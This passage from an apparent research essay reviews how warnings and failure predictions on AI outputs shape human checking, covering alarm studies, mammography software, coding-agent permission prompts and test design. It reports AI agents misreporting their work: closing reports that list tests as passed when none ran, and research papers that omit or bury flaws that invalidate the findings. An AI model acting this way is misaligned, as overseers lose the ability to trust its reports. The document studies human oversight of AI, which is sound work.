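Designers of safety alarms usually set the threshold very low so that the alarm misses as few dangerous events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) describes how, as a result, most alarms are false and people respond more slowly or not at all.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate they expected them to be true. If the reviewer in the example did this with flags that are right 30% of the time, they would check 60 of the 200 flagged reports. With the usual 80 checks of unflagged reports, they would find 17.6 errors. This is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes one flag from another, because if a 30% chance of an error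 justifies checking one flagged report, it justifies checking all 200.

Matching is less of a problem if operators can see which flags are more likely to be right. Wiczorek and Manzey tested this with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant (*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, 2014). Participants did arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system monitored containers of the finished product. The system flagged 68 of every 100 containers, and 43% of the flagged containers were faulty. Some participants saw a red alarm for all 68, while others saw a red alarm for the 16 most likely to be faulty and an amber warning for the other 52. Before deciding whether to repair a container, half of each group could open a picture of its data.

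| | Same alarm for all | Red alarm | Amber warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that were right | 43% | 88% | 29% |
| Repaired, when participants could not check | 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Checked, when they could | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When participants could not check, those with graded alerts made fewer wrong decisions. The percentages suggest that they made fewer unnecessary repairs but did not catch more faults. With a single alarm, participants would have repaired about 20 of the 29 faulty containers and 27 intact ones; with graded alerts, they would have repaired about 19 faulty containers and 13 intact ones. In a follow-up with 44 students, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) also found fewer unnecessary repairs with two or three levels of alert than with a single alarm, but no significant difference in missed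 faults.

Ignoring the amber warnings was the best choice in these experiments because participants lost the same two points for an unnecessary repair as for a missed fault. But ignoring a similar warning would be a bad choice for a clerk who can avoid a $1,200 fee with a one-minute check. This is another reason to state the cost of an error beside its likelihood, since people who see only "3 in 10" may be more inclined to skip the check.

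The bottom row of the table is more encouraging for failure predictions. Participants who could check did so for 92% of the single-level alarms, although most of those alarms were false. People may put up with many false alarms when they can settle each one quickly. In this experiment, though, checking only meant counting marks on a picture, and the main session lasted about 15 minutes. Being able to check also reduced how much arithmetic participants with single-level alarms completed. It did not do so for those with graded alerts, probably because they skipped many of the checks on red alarms.

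Graded alerts don't always help. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and scissors with a simulated aid. Adding two less certain messages to "Danger" and "Safe" made no significant difference when the aid was right 70% or 80% of the time, and made people less accurate when it was right 90% of the time. Only six students used the aid at each accuracy level, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to test graded wording before relying on it.

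### Checks that take too long

If a check takes ten minutes, the 160 checks of flagged reports in the original example take almost 27 hours. A reviewer with 20 hours can make only 120 checks, which would find 28.8 errors if all of them were on flagged reports. Better wording can't make up for the shortfall of almost seven hours. People in this position tend to approve outputs unchecked or look for a quicker check, and both habits are common among programmers who work with AI agents.

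A coding agent may ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. These prompts show how people treat frequent requests for attention, though they are not failure predictions, because they don't name anything likely to be wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier figure, quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), was 93%. These approval rates don't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are harmless.

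Anthropic also ran an experiment that does measure missed dangers. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

That decline looks like habituation, though tiredness could also produce it. But about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so repetition within the session can't be the main reason they approved it. The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, which may have made them less careful than at work. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

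Some prompts give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, an agent may ask to run a setup script that looks routine, and the user would have to read the script to find out what it does. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and another sometimes turned them off.

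People who stop approving each step may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. These users would look careless in a log that recorded only approvals, because it would omit their interruptions.

Developers also use shortcuts when they review an agent's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save a lot of reading, but they are risky. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent's closing report can resemble the original plan more than the actual work, and can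 list tests as passed when none ran. A failure prediction could help by including what the shortcut would miss: "The tests pass, but none of them covers a partial refund. Try one before you merge this."

Reviewers may also become more lenient as they gain experience with agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. They compared each of 400 regular reviewers' earlier reviews with their later ones and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of a reviewer's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

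Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. They acknowledge that they did not measure code quality, and all the main agents received updates during the period. If the code improved, reviewers would have had less to comment on and good reason to approve more. The fall in comments could therefore reflect either carelessness or justified trust. The typical delay between submission and review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because it probably reflects longer waiting rather than longer reading.

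### Why statements get longer

Statements tend to grow because whoever writes one risks blame for a failure it leaves out, while the operator has to read the extra sentences. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds to this pressure by requiring the instructions for a high-risk AI system to describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", but a provider has more to fear from omitting a risk than from writing a long list. Because this duty concerns the instructions, a provider can keep the full list there and attach to each output only the failures that are likely in it.

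Long disclaimers may not offer much legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues infer from this case and from court sanctions against lawyers who filed invented citations that responsibility depends on how an organization verifies AI outputs, not just on whether it disclosed that they might be wrong. The Air Canada case is only indirect evidence about disclaimers, because the dispute was about a correct web page, not a warning beneath the chatbot's answer.

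Training can also reward an AI system for adding caveats. Suppose a scoring program deducts ten points for an error that the model did not mention and one point for an unnecessary warning. The model then scores best by warning about anything with more than a 1-in-11 chance of being wrong. If there is no penalty for unnecessary warnings, it scores best by warning about everything. In the running example, flagging every report gives 100% recall and 10% precision, but doesn't help the reviewer choose which reports to open. Some medical disclaimers have nearly disappeared, so this outcome is not inevitable. The penalty for unnecessary warnings has to reflect how much of the operator's time they take.

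More information can make people worse at finding errors, even when all of it is accurate. In a series of experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 people estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some participants could see how the model calculated each price, while others saw only its inputs and its answer. Those who saw the calculation were less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. The experiments did not test the length of warnings, but they are a good reason to leave the background to an error out of the statement or put it behind a link.

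### Showing fewer flags

Flags also accumulate when several teams each add a reasonable number. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (2025) simulated alarms for nine symptoms that might get worse after treatment. When the system flagged the riskiest 10% of treatments for each symptom, 36% of all treatments had at least one alarm.

The researchers tried two ways of bringing the total down to 10%. One gave every symptom an equal, much smaller share of the alarms, which raised precision but lowered recall. The other raised an alarm only when the predicted risk was at least 41%. That improved precision for seven of the nine symptoms but eliminated all alarms for anxiety and nausea. Nausea alarms had been right 28.5% of the time under the original rule, three times the rate at which nausea worsened overall, so clinicians would have lost some useful warnings.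 The simulation did not test whether clinicians would pay more attention to the remaining alarms.

A threshold based only on likelihood will also remove warnings about rare but expensive errors. A developer can avoid this by ranking warnings by the average cost of skipping the check, so that a 30% chance of a $1,200 error and a 3% chance of a $12,000 error get the same priority.

There is some evidence from practice that cutting alerts helps. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a medical center whose new system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and introduced stricter criteria, which reduced alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. But the acceptance rate would rise even if no one became more attentive, because the center had removed alerts that clinicians were right to ignore.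 A better test would count how often clinicians responded to the significant alerts before and after the change.

The running example shows when a limit on flags is worthwhile. Suppose the developer halves the number of flags, keeping those on the reports most likely to contain errors. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the 100 reports still flagged contain about 40 errors, and the 900 unflagged reports contain 60. The reviewer still checks 10% of the unflagged reports.

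| Flags | Share of flagged reports checked | Total checks | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 240 | 41.6 |
| 200 | 40% | 160 | 22.4 |
| 100 | 80% | 170 | 30.4 |
| 100 | 40% | 130 | 17.6 |

If the reviewer was already checking 80% of the flagged reports, they catch about 11 fewer errors under the limit. If checking had dropped to 40%, the limit helps only if it raises the share above 55%. A developer should therefore measure, before and after imposing a limit, what share of flagged reports the reviewer checks.

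### Removing old flags and varying the rest

A flag can become useless when an update fixes the problem behind it. The developer can notice this by recording what each check finds. In the running example, the reviewer finds an error in 24% of the flagged reports they check. If the flags are still that accurate, there is only about a 3% chance that 20 checks will find fewer than two errors. A result that low is a good reason to measure the flag's precision again and withdraw the flag if its precision has dropped. The record covers only reports that someone checks, so a flag that everyone ignores can stay wrong indefinitely unless the organization checks a few of the flagged reports at random.

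Information about a single case can also make a flag unnecessary. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) applies this idea to patients whose records show they have tolerated a drug despite a recorded allergy. Similarly, a system that reads invoices could stop warning about a supplier's unusual date format once someone has confirmed how to read it.

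Rare but serious failures need different treatment, because a long period without an error doesn't make the warning wrong. Operators are likely to forget such failures if they only read about them once. In Beggiato and Krems (2013), *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, 51 people drove a simulator three times over six weeks with a system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. All of them read a description of the system beforehand, but limitations they read about but never encountered tended to fade from their understanding. A warning about a rare failure should therefore appear when the conditions for it arise, not only in a manual or a training session.

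The developer can vary the appearance of flags that are accurate and still needed. In the app experiment by Vance and colleagues, this kept the refusal rate 21 percentage points higher after three weeks. The changes must not alter a flag's meaning, so if red marks a likely error, the developer should vary the position, symbol or animation but not the color. The developer should remove inaccurate flags first, because an eye-catching false alarm still wastes the operator's time.

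## Checking whether operators relax where nothing is predicted

Operators who act on every flag can still be falsely reassured about everything else and become careless with it. They may leave unflagged reports unopened because those reports look safe next to flagged ones. Or, when a report names a few of its own flaws, they may trust the rest of it, checking only those flaws before accepting the conclusion.

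Cabrera and colleagues found that people relied more on the mock AI for items without a description, but this did little harm because the AI rarely erred on those items. Research on breast screening shows what can happen when a system often fails to flag cancers.

### When other outputs carry the flags

Computer-aided detection software marks possible cancers on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. In a British trial with 50 film readers and 180 cases, one such program had no significant effect on how many cancers readers caught or how many healthy women they cleared. But the program missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers respond when it fails.

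Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The set included 30 cancers, and the software missed 20 of them. It placed no marks on nine of these cases and marked only places away from the cancer on the other eleven. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the software's marks, and 19 other readers judged them without. A decision was correct if the reader recalled a woman with cancer for further tests or did not recall a healthy one.

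| Type of case | Correct with the marks | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in other places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, some marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The differences were significant for both kinds of missed cancer. After asking six experienced readers about each of these cancers, the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the films. Readers caught 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

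Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they added the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. Readers with the software also did nine points worse on correctly marked cancers, though the difference was not significant, and they recalled fewer healthy women. They may therefore have been less inclined to recall anyone. If that general difference explains nine points of the gap on every kind of cancer, about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers remain unexplained, but only 4 of the 13 points on cancers with marks elsewhere.

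By this rough estimate, a mark in the wrong place did less harm than no mark, even though it can draw attention away from the cancer. This may be because any mark gives the reader a reason to study the film, and they may then find the cancer. Similarly, a failure prediction that names the wrong entry might do less damage than no prediction, because the reviewer at least opens the report.

Readers may have looked less carefully at films without marks, or they may have noticed something suspicious and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues consider both explanations plausible and could not separate them. Persuading operators to open more unflagged reports would help only with the lack of attention, since an operator who opens a report could still accept a strange figure because it has no flag.

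The readers had been told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, so instructions alone don't seem to prevent the problem. Some readers also didn't notice how much worse the software was performing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because they saw fewer distracting ones.

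A missing label can also make a false statement more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people true and false news headlines formatted as Facebook posts. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. The two experiments had 6,739 US participants in total, according to MIT News.

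Pennycook and colleagues explain that people treat a story without a warning as one that fact-checkers have validated. They add that false stories are much easier to produce than to debunk, so many will never get a warning. The experiments are less direct evidence about checking than the mammography study, because they measured what people believed about the headlines, not whether they looked anything up.

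### When the output names some of its flaws

Disclosing a system's weaknesses can make people rely on it more. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked university students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. This explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

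More reliance helps when people would otherwise abandon a reliable aid after a few mistakes. But the explanation seems to have reassured the students without helping them tell a good aid from a bad one. Perhaps mistakes with a known cause feel less threatening. A failure prediction that explains a weakness could have the same effect, although the explanation in these studies was about the aid in general, not a particular answer.

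A recent experiment that used arguments about particular answers suggests the opposite. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, an older model. The researchers chose problems that participants were unlikely to be able to solve themselves. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

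| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The group that saw arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than the group that saw the answer alone. If naming weaknesses made people trust an answer regardless of its quality, that group should have accepted more wrong answers. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 14 points, and none of the differences in the right-hand column is larger than that.

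Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that measure, the group that saw no explanation did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 41% to 44% in the other groups. Compared with showing the answer alone, the one-sided argument led people to accept slightly more wrong answers and many more right ones.

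Arguments on both sides may not help everyone. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, 61.5% of judgments were correct when they saw these arguments and 80% when they saw only the answer. These subgroups were even smaller, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Both experiments leave open what happens when a list of flaws omits the most serious one. AI research agents often write such lists. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on eight models on 100 research tasks based on published papers. Seventy of the tasks were open-ended and required the agents to investigate a question, write a paper with a limitations section, and then review their own work. A separate agent based on Claude Opus 5 compared the results of all 800 runs with the code, data and logs behind them.

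In one run, an agent based on GLM-5.2 studied how small and medium-sized companies adopt digital technology. Its paper ranked a shortage of skills as the most important barrier to remove. The ranking depended on weights the agent had chosen itself, so different weights could have put another barrier first. The paper listed five limitations but not this one. It also described a robustness test that varied the weights by up to 40%. Skills still came first 68% of the time, which could reassure a reader even though the test can't show that the original weights were right.

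The judge also faulted the paper for not disclosing that it answered a different question from the original study, which had measured prediction error. This criticism is less convincing because the agent received only the background and the open question, so it may not have known what the original study measured. But the missing limitation about the weights was enough to invalidate the ranking, and a reader could have followed up all five listed limitations without discovering it.

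Fei and colleagues report that 498 of the 800 runs (62%) omitted a limitation serious enough to invalidate the findings. The judge flagged the same problem, with some qualification, in another 143. Clear cases ranged from 52 of 100 runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 79 of 100 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

These figures may be too high, because the judge normally had to report at least three problems with the writing in every run, which encourages borderline findings. On 50 runs that human experts also labeled, the experts agreed with 85% of the problems the judge reported, and the judge found 81% of those the experts reported. But both percentages are averages across 45 kinds of problem, and the researchers do not give a separate figure for omitted limitations. They also did not show the papers to readers, so nobody knows how many people the incomplete lists would have misled.

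Sometimes the agent did write down the decisive flaw, but far from the claim it undermined. One agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load. In its review section, it wrote that the network was almost certainly broken and the main finding "therefore uninterpretable". The abstract still reported that the simple model was 22.4% better. According to the judge, agents identified a serious flaw in their own work and delivered the work without fixing the flaw in 660 of the 800 runs.

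### When relaxing is reasonable

Operators with limited time should check unflagged outputs less if those outputs really are safer. In the running example, 5% of the unflagged reports contain an error, compared with 30% of the flagged ones.

Alberdi and colleagues make a similar point about mammograms. The software marked most healthy cases somewhere, so the absence of marks was informative. Judging by the composition of the original trial's sets, roughly 15% of unmarked cases had cancer, compared with a third of all cases. Readers who were unsure about a healthy case without the software tended to decide better with it, possibly because the absence of marks reassured them.

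In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases had cancer. Readers who had learned from the trial that unmarked films were fairly safe had no warning that this had changed. Trusting unmarked films, which had been sensible in the trial, was now dangerous, so an organization has to keep measuring how many errors its flags miss.

Suppose the developer still flags 200 reports and the reviewer still checks 80% of those and 10% of the rest. With recall written as a fraction,

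errors found = 8 + 56 × recall

Following the flags finds more errors than the 300 random checks, which found 24, only if the flags cover more than about 29% of all errors. If the reviewer stopped checking unflagged reports, that threshold would rise to 37.5%. If the flags cover less than 20% of errors, unflagged reports are more likely to contain an error than flagged ones, so the reviewer is checking less where errors are more likely.

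Recall counts all errors equally, and a good average can hide harm to particular cases. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, describes a reanalysis of the British trial that found the software had both good and bad effects, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes the choice as a balance between gains for some patients and harm to others.

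Suppose that ten of the 100 errors in the running example are grave and that eight of those ten are in unflagged reports.

| | 300 random checks | 240 checks with flags | 300 checks with flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reports checked | – | 160 | 200 |
| Unflagged reports checked | – | 80 | 100 |
| All errors found | 24 | 41.6 | 52 |
| Grave errors found | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

With flags and 240 checks, the reviewer finds about 18 more ordinary errors than with random checking, but about 0.5 fewer grave ones. Ignoring the value of the 60 saved checks, the flags do more harm than good only if a grave error is at least 38 times as costly as an ordinary one. That could easily be true if an ordinary error costs $100 and a grave one sends $50,000 to the wrong account.

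The loss here comes entirely from making fewer checks. Two of the 200 flagged reports and eight of the 800 unflagged ones contain a grave error, a rate of 1% in both groups, so the flags give no information about grave errors. If the reviewer spends the 60 saved checks on more reports, the number of grave errors found returns to 2.4. But if all ten grave errors were in unflagged reports, the same 300 checks would find only one, because the flags would direct the reviewer to other reports.

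### Making unflagged outputs less reassuring

The headline experiments offer the most direct evidence for a remedy. MIT News reports that tagging true stories "Verified" eliminated the problem. Readers had less reason to assume that an untagged story had passed a check when both kinds of tag were in use.

For the payment report, a developer could state what the system compared and what it left out:

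> Supplier names were compared with the approved supplier list, and no differences were found. Due dates were compared with the scans, and one possible error was found in row 14. Totals were not examined.

None of these studies tested a line such as "Totals: not examined", so the evidence for using one is indirect. The line should also change with the work done, because a fixed line would become another general warning.

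"No differences found" has to describe a real comparison with something independent. Otherwise the developer has replaced one source of false reassurance with another, like the misleading figures in the study by Behzad and colleagues. Marking reliable entries also doesn't always add much. In the SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people did only slightly better when the other numbers were marked green as well.

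Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs shows how safe they are. The reviewer in the example already checks 80 unflagged reports and finds about three errors. That gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 11%, which is too wide to show whether unflagged reports are safer than average. After five such rounds, with 16 errors in 400 reports, the interval narrows to about 2% to 6%. This is below the 8% error rate that random checks of all reports would find, so the reviewer would then have good evidence that the unflagged ones are safer.

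Random sampling is slow to reveal grave errors. If 800 unflagged reports contain eight of them, 80 random checks have roughly an even chance of finding none. The reviewer can do better by choosing some reports by what is at stake. If all eight errors are among the 160 unflagged reports with the largest payments, 80 checks in that group would find about three, while 80 random checks across all 800 would find fewer than one on average. Some checks should stay random, because a sample of large payments can't show how common errors are in the rest.

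Sampling helps less when the operator opens a report and trusts it because it lists its flaws. In that case, the developer can require the list to start with the most serious reason the main conclusion could be wrong, and place that reason beside the conclusion. For the study of small companies, it might read: "Skills rank first because the model gives them the largest weight. Changing the weights would show whether the ranking holds." The results for arguments on both sides give this idea some support but are too uncertain to establish that it works.

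An agent that has overlooked or left out the most serious flaw may do so again when asked to name it. A second system can write the list instead, if it has access to the files behind the output. Fei and colleagues compared a judging agent, which could open those files and rerun calculations, with a model that saw only the transcript and was prompted once. The agent found 81% of the problems that human experts had identified, compared with 64% for the model, and raised fewer false alarms. But the agent also had more detailed instructions and could take 90 minutes or more per run, so access to the files may explain only part of the improvement.

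Fei and colleagues also suggest that when the agent's own review calls a result uninterpretable, the software could hold back the report until the agent changes the result or the claim. They did not test this. An agent could respond by writing milder reviews, so an organization that adopts this rule should have another system or a person write the review.

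## Testing whether the statement changes behaviour

After an organization writes failure predictions and decides where to show them, it still has to test whether operators act on them. Existing studies are a limited guide, because most recorded only whether people ended up relying on the AI's advice. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people handle AI advice and mark what each one examines. All 18 examine reliance, six examine checking, and two examine doubt about the answer.

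Six is a generous count because it includes the study by Cabrera and colleagues, which did not measure checking. Blanchard and colleagues also found that field studies are rare, so little is known about people using an organization's AI system for their own purposes.

### Why trust and accuracy can't replace a measure of checking

The easiest test is to ask operators whether they trust the AI less, but lower trust may not lead to more checking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that people also follow advice to save time or reduce their workload. Asking operators how satisfied they are is no better. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people in the car-comparison research by Spatharioti and colleagues found an AI search tool more satisfying even when it made their decisions less accurate.

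Surveys can also miss the users who are least likely to act on a tool's warnings. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that flags possible errors in clinicians' work at a chain of clinics in Nairobi. All 36 users who answered an anonymous survey said the tool improved their care. But 21 of the 57 users didn't answer, and the clinicians who left the most serious alerts unresolved were getting worse again toward the end of the study.

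Final accuracy is more informative than trust, but it doesn't show how the operator made the decision. An operator who corrects the date in row 14 may have opened the invoice, remembered the right date or guessed. Overall accuracy can also stay the same if operators find more errors in flagged outputs but fewer in unflagged ones.

Effects on outcomes further from the decision are even harder to detect. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that the AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. The medical information service epocrates reports that a trial in such a setting would need more than 100,000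 patients to detect a modest improvement in outcomes. An organization with a few dozen operators should therefore measure checks and errors found rather than wait for its losses or complaints to change.

### Four versions of the same outputs

A good test randomly assigns operators to one of four groups, or arms. Everyone reviews the same outputs, but the statements differ.

| Arm | What operators see |
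|---|---|
| No statement | The output alone |
| General warning | "This report may contain errors. Please verify important information." |
| Real prediction | The failure predictions the system would normally attach |
| Sham prediction | The same number and kind of predictions, attached to randomly chosen outputs |

Each comparison between arms answers a different question.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
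|---|---|
| General warning and no statement | The effect of a reminder that errors are possible |
| Real prediction and no statement | The full effect of the predictions |
| Real prediction and general warning | The benefit of naming a failure over a notice that costs almost nothing to write |
| Sham prediction and no statement | The effect of having a specific statement on the screen, whether or not it is accurate |
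| Real prediction and sham prediction | The value of the information in the prediction |

The sham arm is the easiest to leave out. Conlon and colleagues left their random reports out of the main comparison of failed robot missions. Without a sham arm, a developer may attribute an effect to the accuracy of the predictions when any interruption would have had the same effect. For example, Kim and colleagues found that random hedges improved accuracy when half of the AI's answers were wrong.

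*Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested warnings on AI agents rather than people. Agents based on two models each worked through 57 multi-step tasks. In one arm, software attached a cautionary message to a tool's result when it detected a problem there. In the sham arm, it held the same message back and attached it to a later result that looked normal. The agents completed 26 of the 114 tasks without warnings, 33 with correctly placed warnings and 32 with misplaced ones. The difference between correctly placed and misplaced warnings was 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to 6.1. Without the sham arm, readers could easily have attributed the gain of about 6 points over no warnings to correct placement.

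The developer can make sham predictions by moving real ones to other outputs. The details have to fit the new output, because a warning about row 14 is obviously false in a report with ten rows. Sham predictions shouldn't appear in live work, where they could lead someone to miss a real error. It is safer to run this part of the test on old outputs whose errors the organization already knows.

### Seeding the errors

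The test needs outputs with known errors, or nobody can count how many the operators miss. If the old outputs contain too few, the developer can deliberately add some, called seeded errors.

The mixture should match the system's real precision and recall. With the figures from the running example, an operator who reviews 60 reports would see 12 flags and six reports with an error. Three or four of those six would be flagged and the rest would not. The other eight or nine flags would be on correct reports, which show how often people reject good work because of a false alarm. Only the errors in unflagged reports can reveal false reassurance.

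Some flagged reports should also contain a different error from the one named, since real predictions sometimes point to the date when the mistake is in the total. If every flag in the test names the right error, the results will overstate how much the predictions help.

Airports have long used seeded errors in live work. Their software projects images of guns, bombs and other threats onto X-rays of real luggage, records whether the security officer notices, and gives feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of these images. But when 51 officers rated a sample of 600, they judged 34% unrealistic because the item seemed to pass through other objects, seemed to sit at an odd angle, or was somewhere no attacker would have hidden it. The share was 65%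 for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags.

An officer who learns to spot fake weapons will score well without being any better at finding real ones. One way to avoid this problem when testing how people check AI outputs is to reuse mistakes the AI system has actually made. For example, an invoice date with a handwritten 1 misread as a 7 is more realistic than a random date someone typed in.

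When a study seeds errors in live work, the software has to restore the correct value as soon as the operator has decided, before anyone pays the invoice. Immediate feedback may make operators more careful, so every arm should get the same feedback.

### What to count

The table applies the main measures to the running example. It assumes that a check takes ten minutes and that the reviewer never rejects a correct report.

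| Measure | Formula | No statement | Real predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking rate, flagged | flagged outputs checked ÷ flagged outputs | 30% | 80% |
| Checking rate, unflagged | unflagged outputs checked ÷ unflagged outputs | 30% | 10% |
| Errors found per check | errors found ÷ outputs checked | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Success of checks | errors found ÷ wrong outputs checked | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 76% | 58% |
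| Right outputs rejected | right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | 0% | 0% |
| Time spent | total review time ÷ outputs | 3.0 min | 2.4 min |

In the arm where operators see no predictions, an output counts as "flagged" if it would have carried one. The software therefore has to generate and record predictions in every arm, even where it doesn't show them. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether operators who see predictions do worse on unflagged outputs than they would have without them.

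No single measure is enough to test whether the statement changes how people check. Suppose a reviewer rejects all 200 flagged reports without opening them and accepts the other 800. Only 40% of wrong reports get through, compared with 58% when a reviewer uses the flags carefully, and the review takes almost no time. But the reviewer has checked nothing and has rejected 140 of the 900 correct reports, or 16%.

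The number of errors found per check can also be misleading on its own. A reviewer who checks only the ten most suspicious reports may find an error in most of them and still miss nearly all the errors in the batch.

An error should count as found only if the operator identifies it, because someone may reject a report with a wrong date only because they think a correct total is wrong. The developer should also record whether the operator corrected everything that depended on the error, such as a late fee calculated from the date.

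Doubt is harder to measure because asking about it can create it. Liu and colleagues asked people to think aloud in a pilot of their study, but unsupervised participants stopped talking and supervised ones found the task more demanding. One solution is to ask a random half of the operators in each arm, after each decision, how likely they think the output was to contain an error. If that half checks more often than the other half, the question has influenced their behaviour, and the developer should measure checking only in the half that wasn't asked.

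### Getting the measures from logs

Liu and colleagues show how detailed such records can be. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, deletions, the length of copied and pasted text, switches between tabs, and pauses of more than three seconds. The chatbot's summary of a 700-word article contained 11 seeded errors, and its suggestions for a trip to Copenhagen contained 20, such as wrong admission prices. For these two tasks, the researchers calculated

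overreliance = seeded errors kept in the final answer ÷ all seeded errors

In open-ended work, the formula can count an error as caught even if the person never noticed it. For example, someone who leaves a museum out of the itinerary also leaves out its false admission price. A test of failure predictions can avoid this by requiring participants to accept, correct or reject each output.

The researchers used software to group similar sequences of logged actions, then compared the groups with people's overreliance scores. In the travel task, people with high overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit the text. People with low overreliance pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. They were also more likely to read the task closely before they started.

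Counting window switches would have been misleading, though. In the survival quiz, some people who heavily overrelied on the chatbot switched windows three or four times in ten seconds because they were copying its ranking into the answer form one item at a time. A log therefore has to record which source the operator opened, not only that they left the page.

These patterns are correlations, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the 15-minute limit on each task may have produced some of them. They also had too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. Heavy copying therefore justifies a closer look at how a tool is used, but not labelling an individual operator careless.

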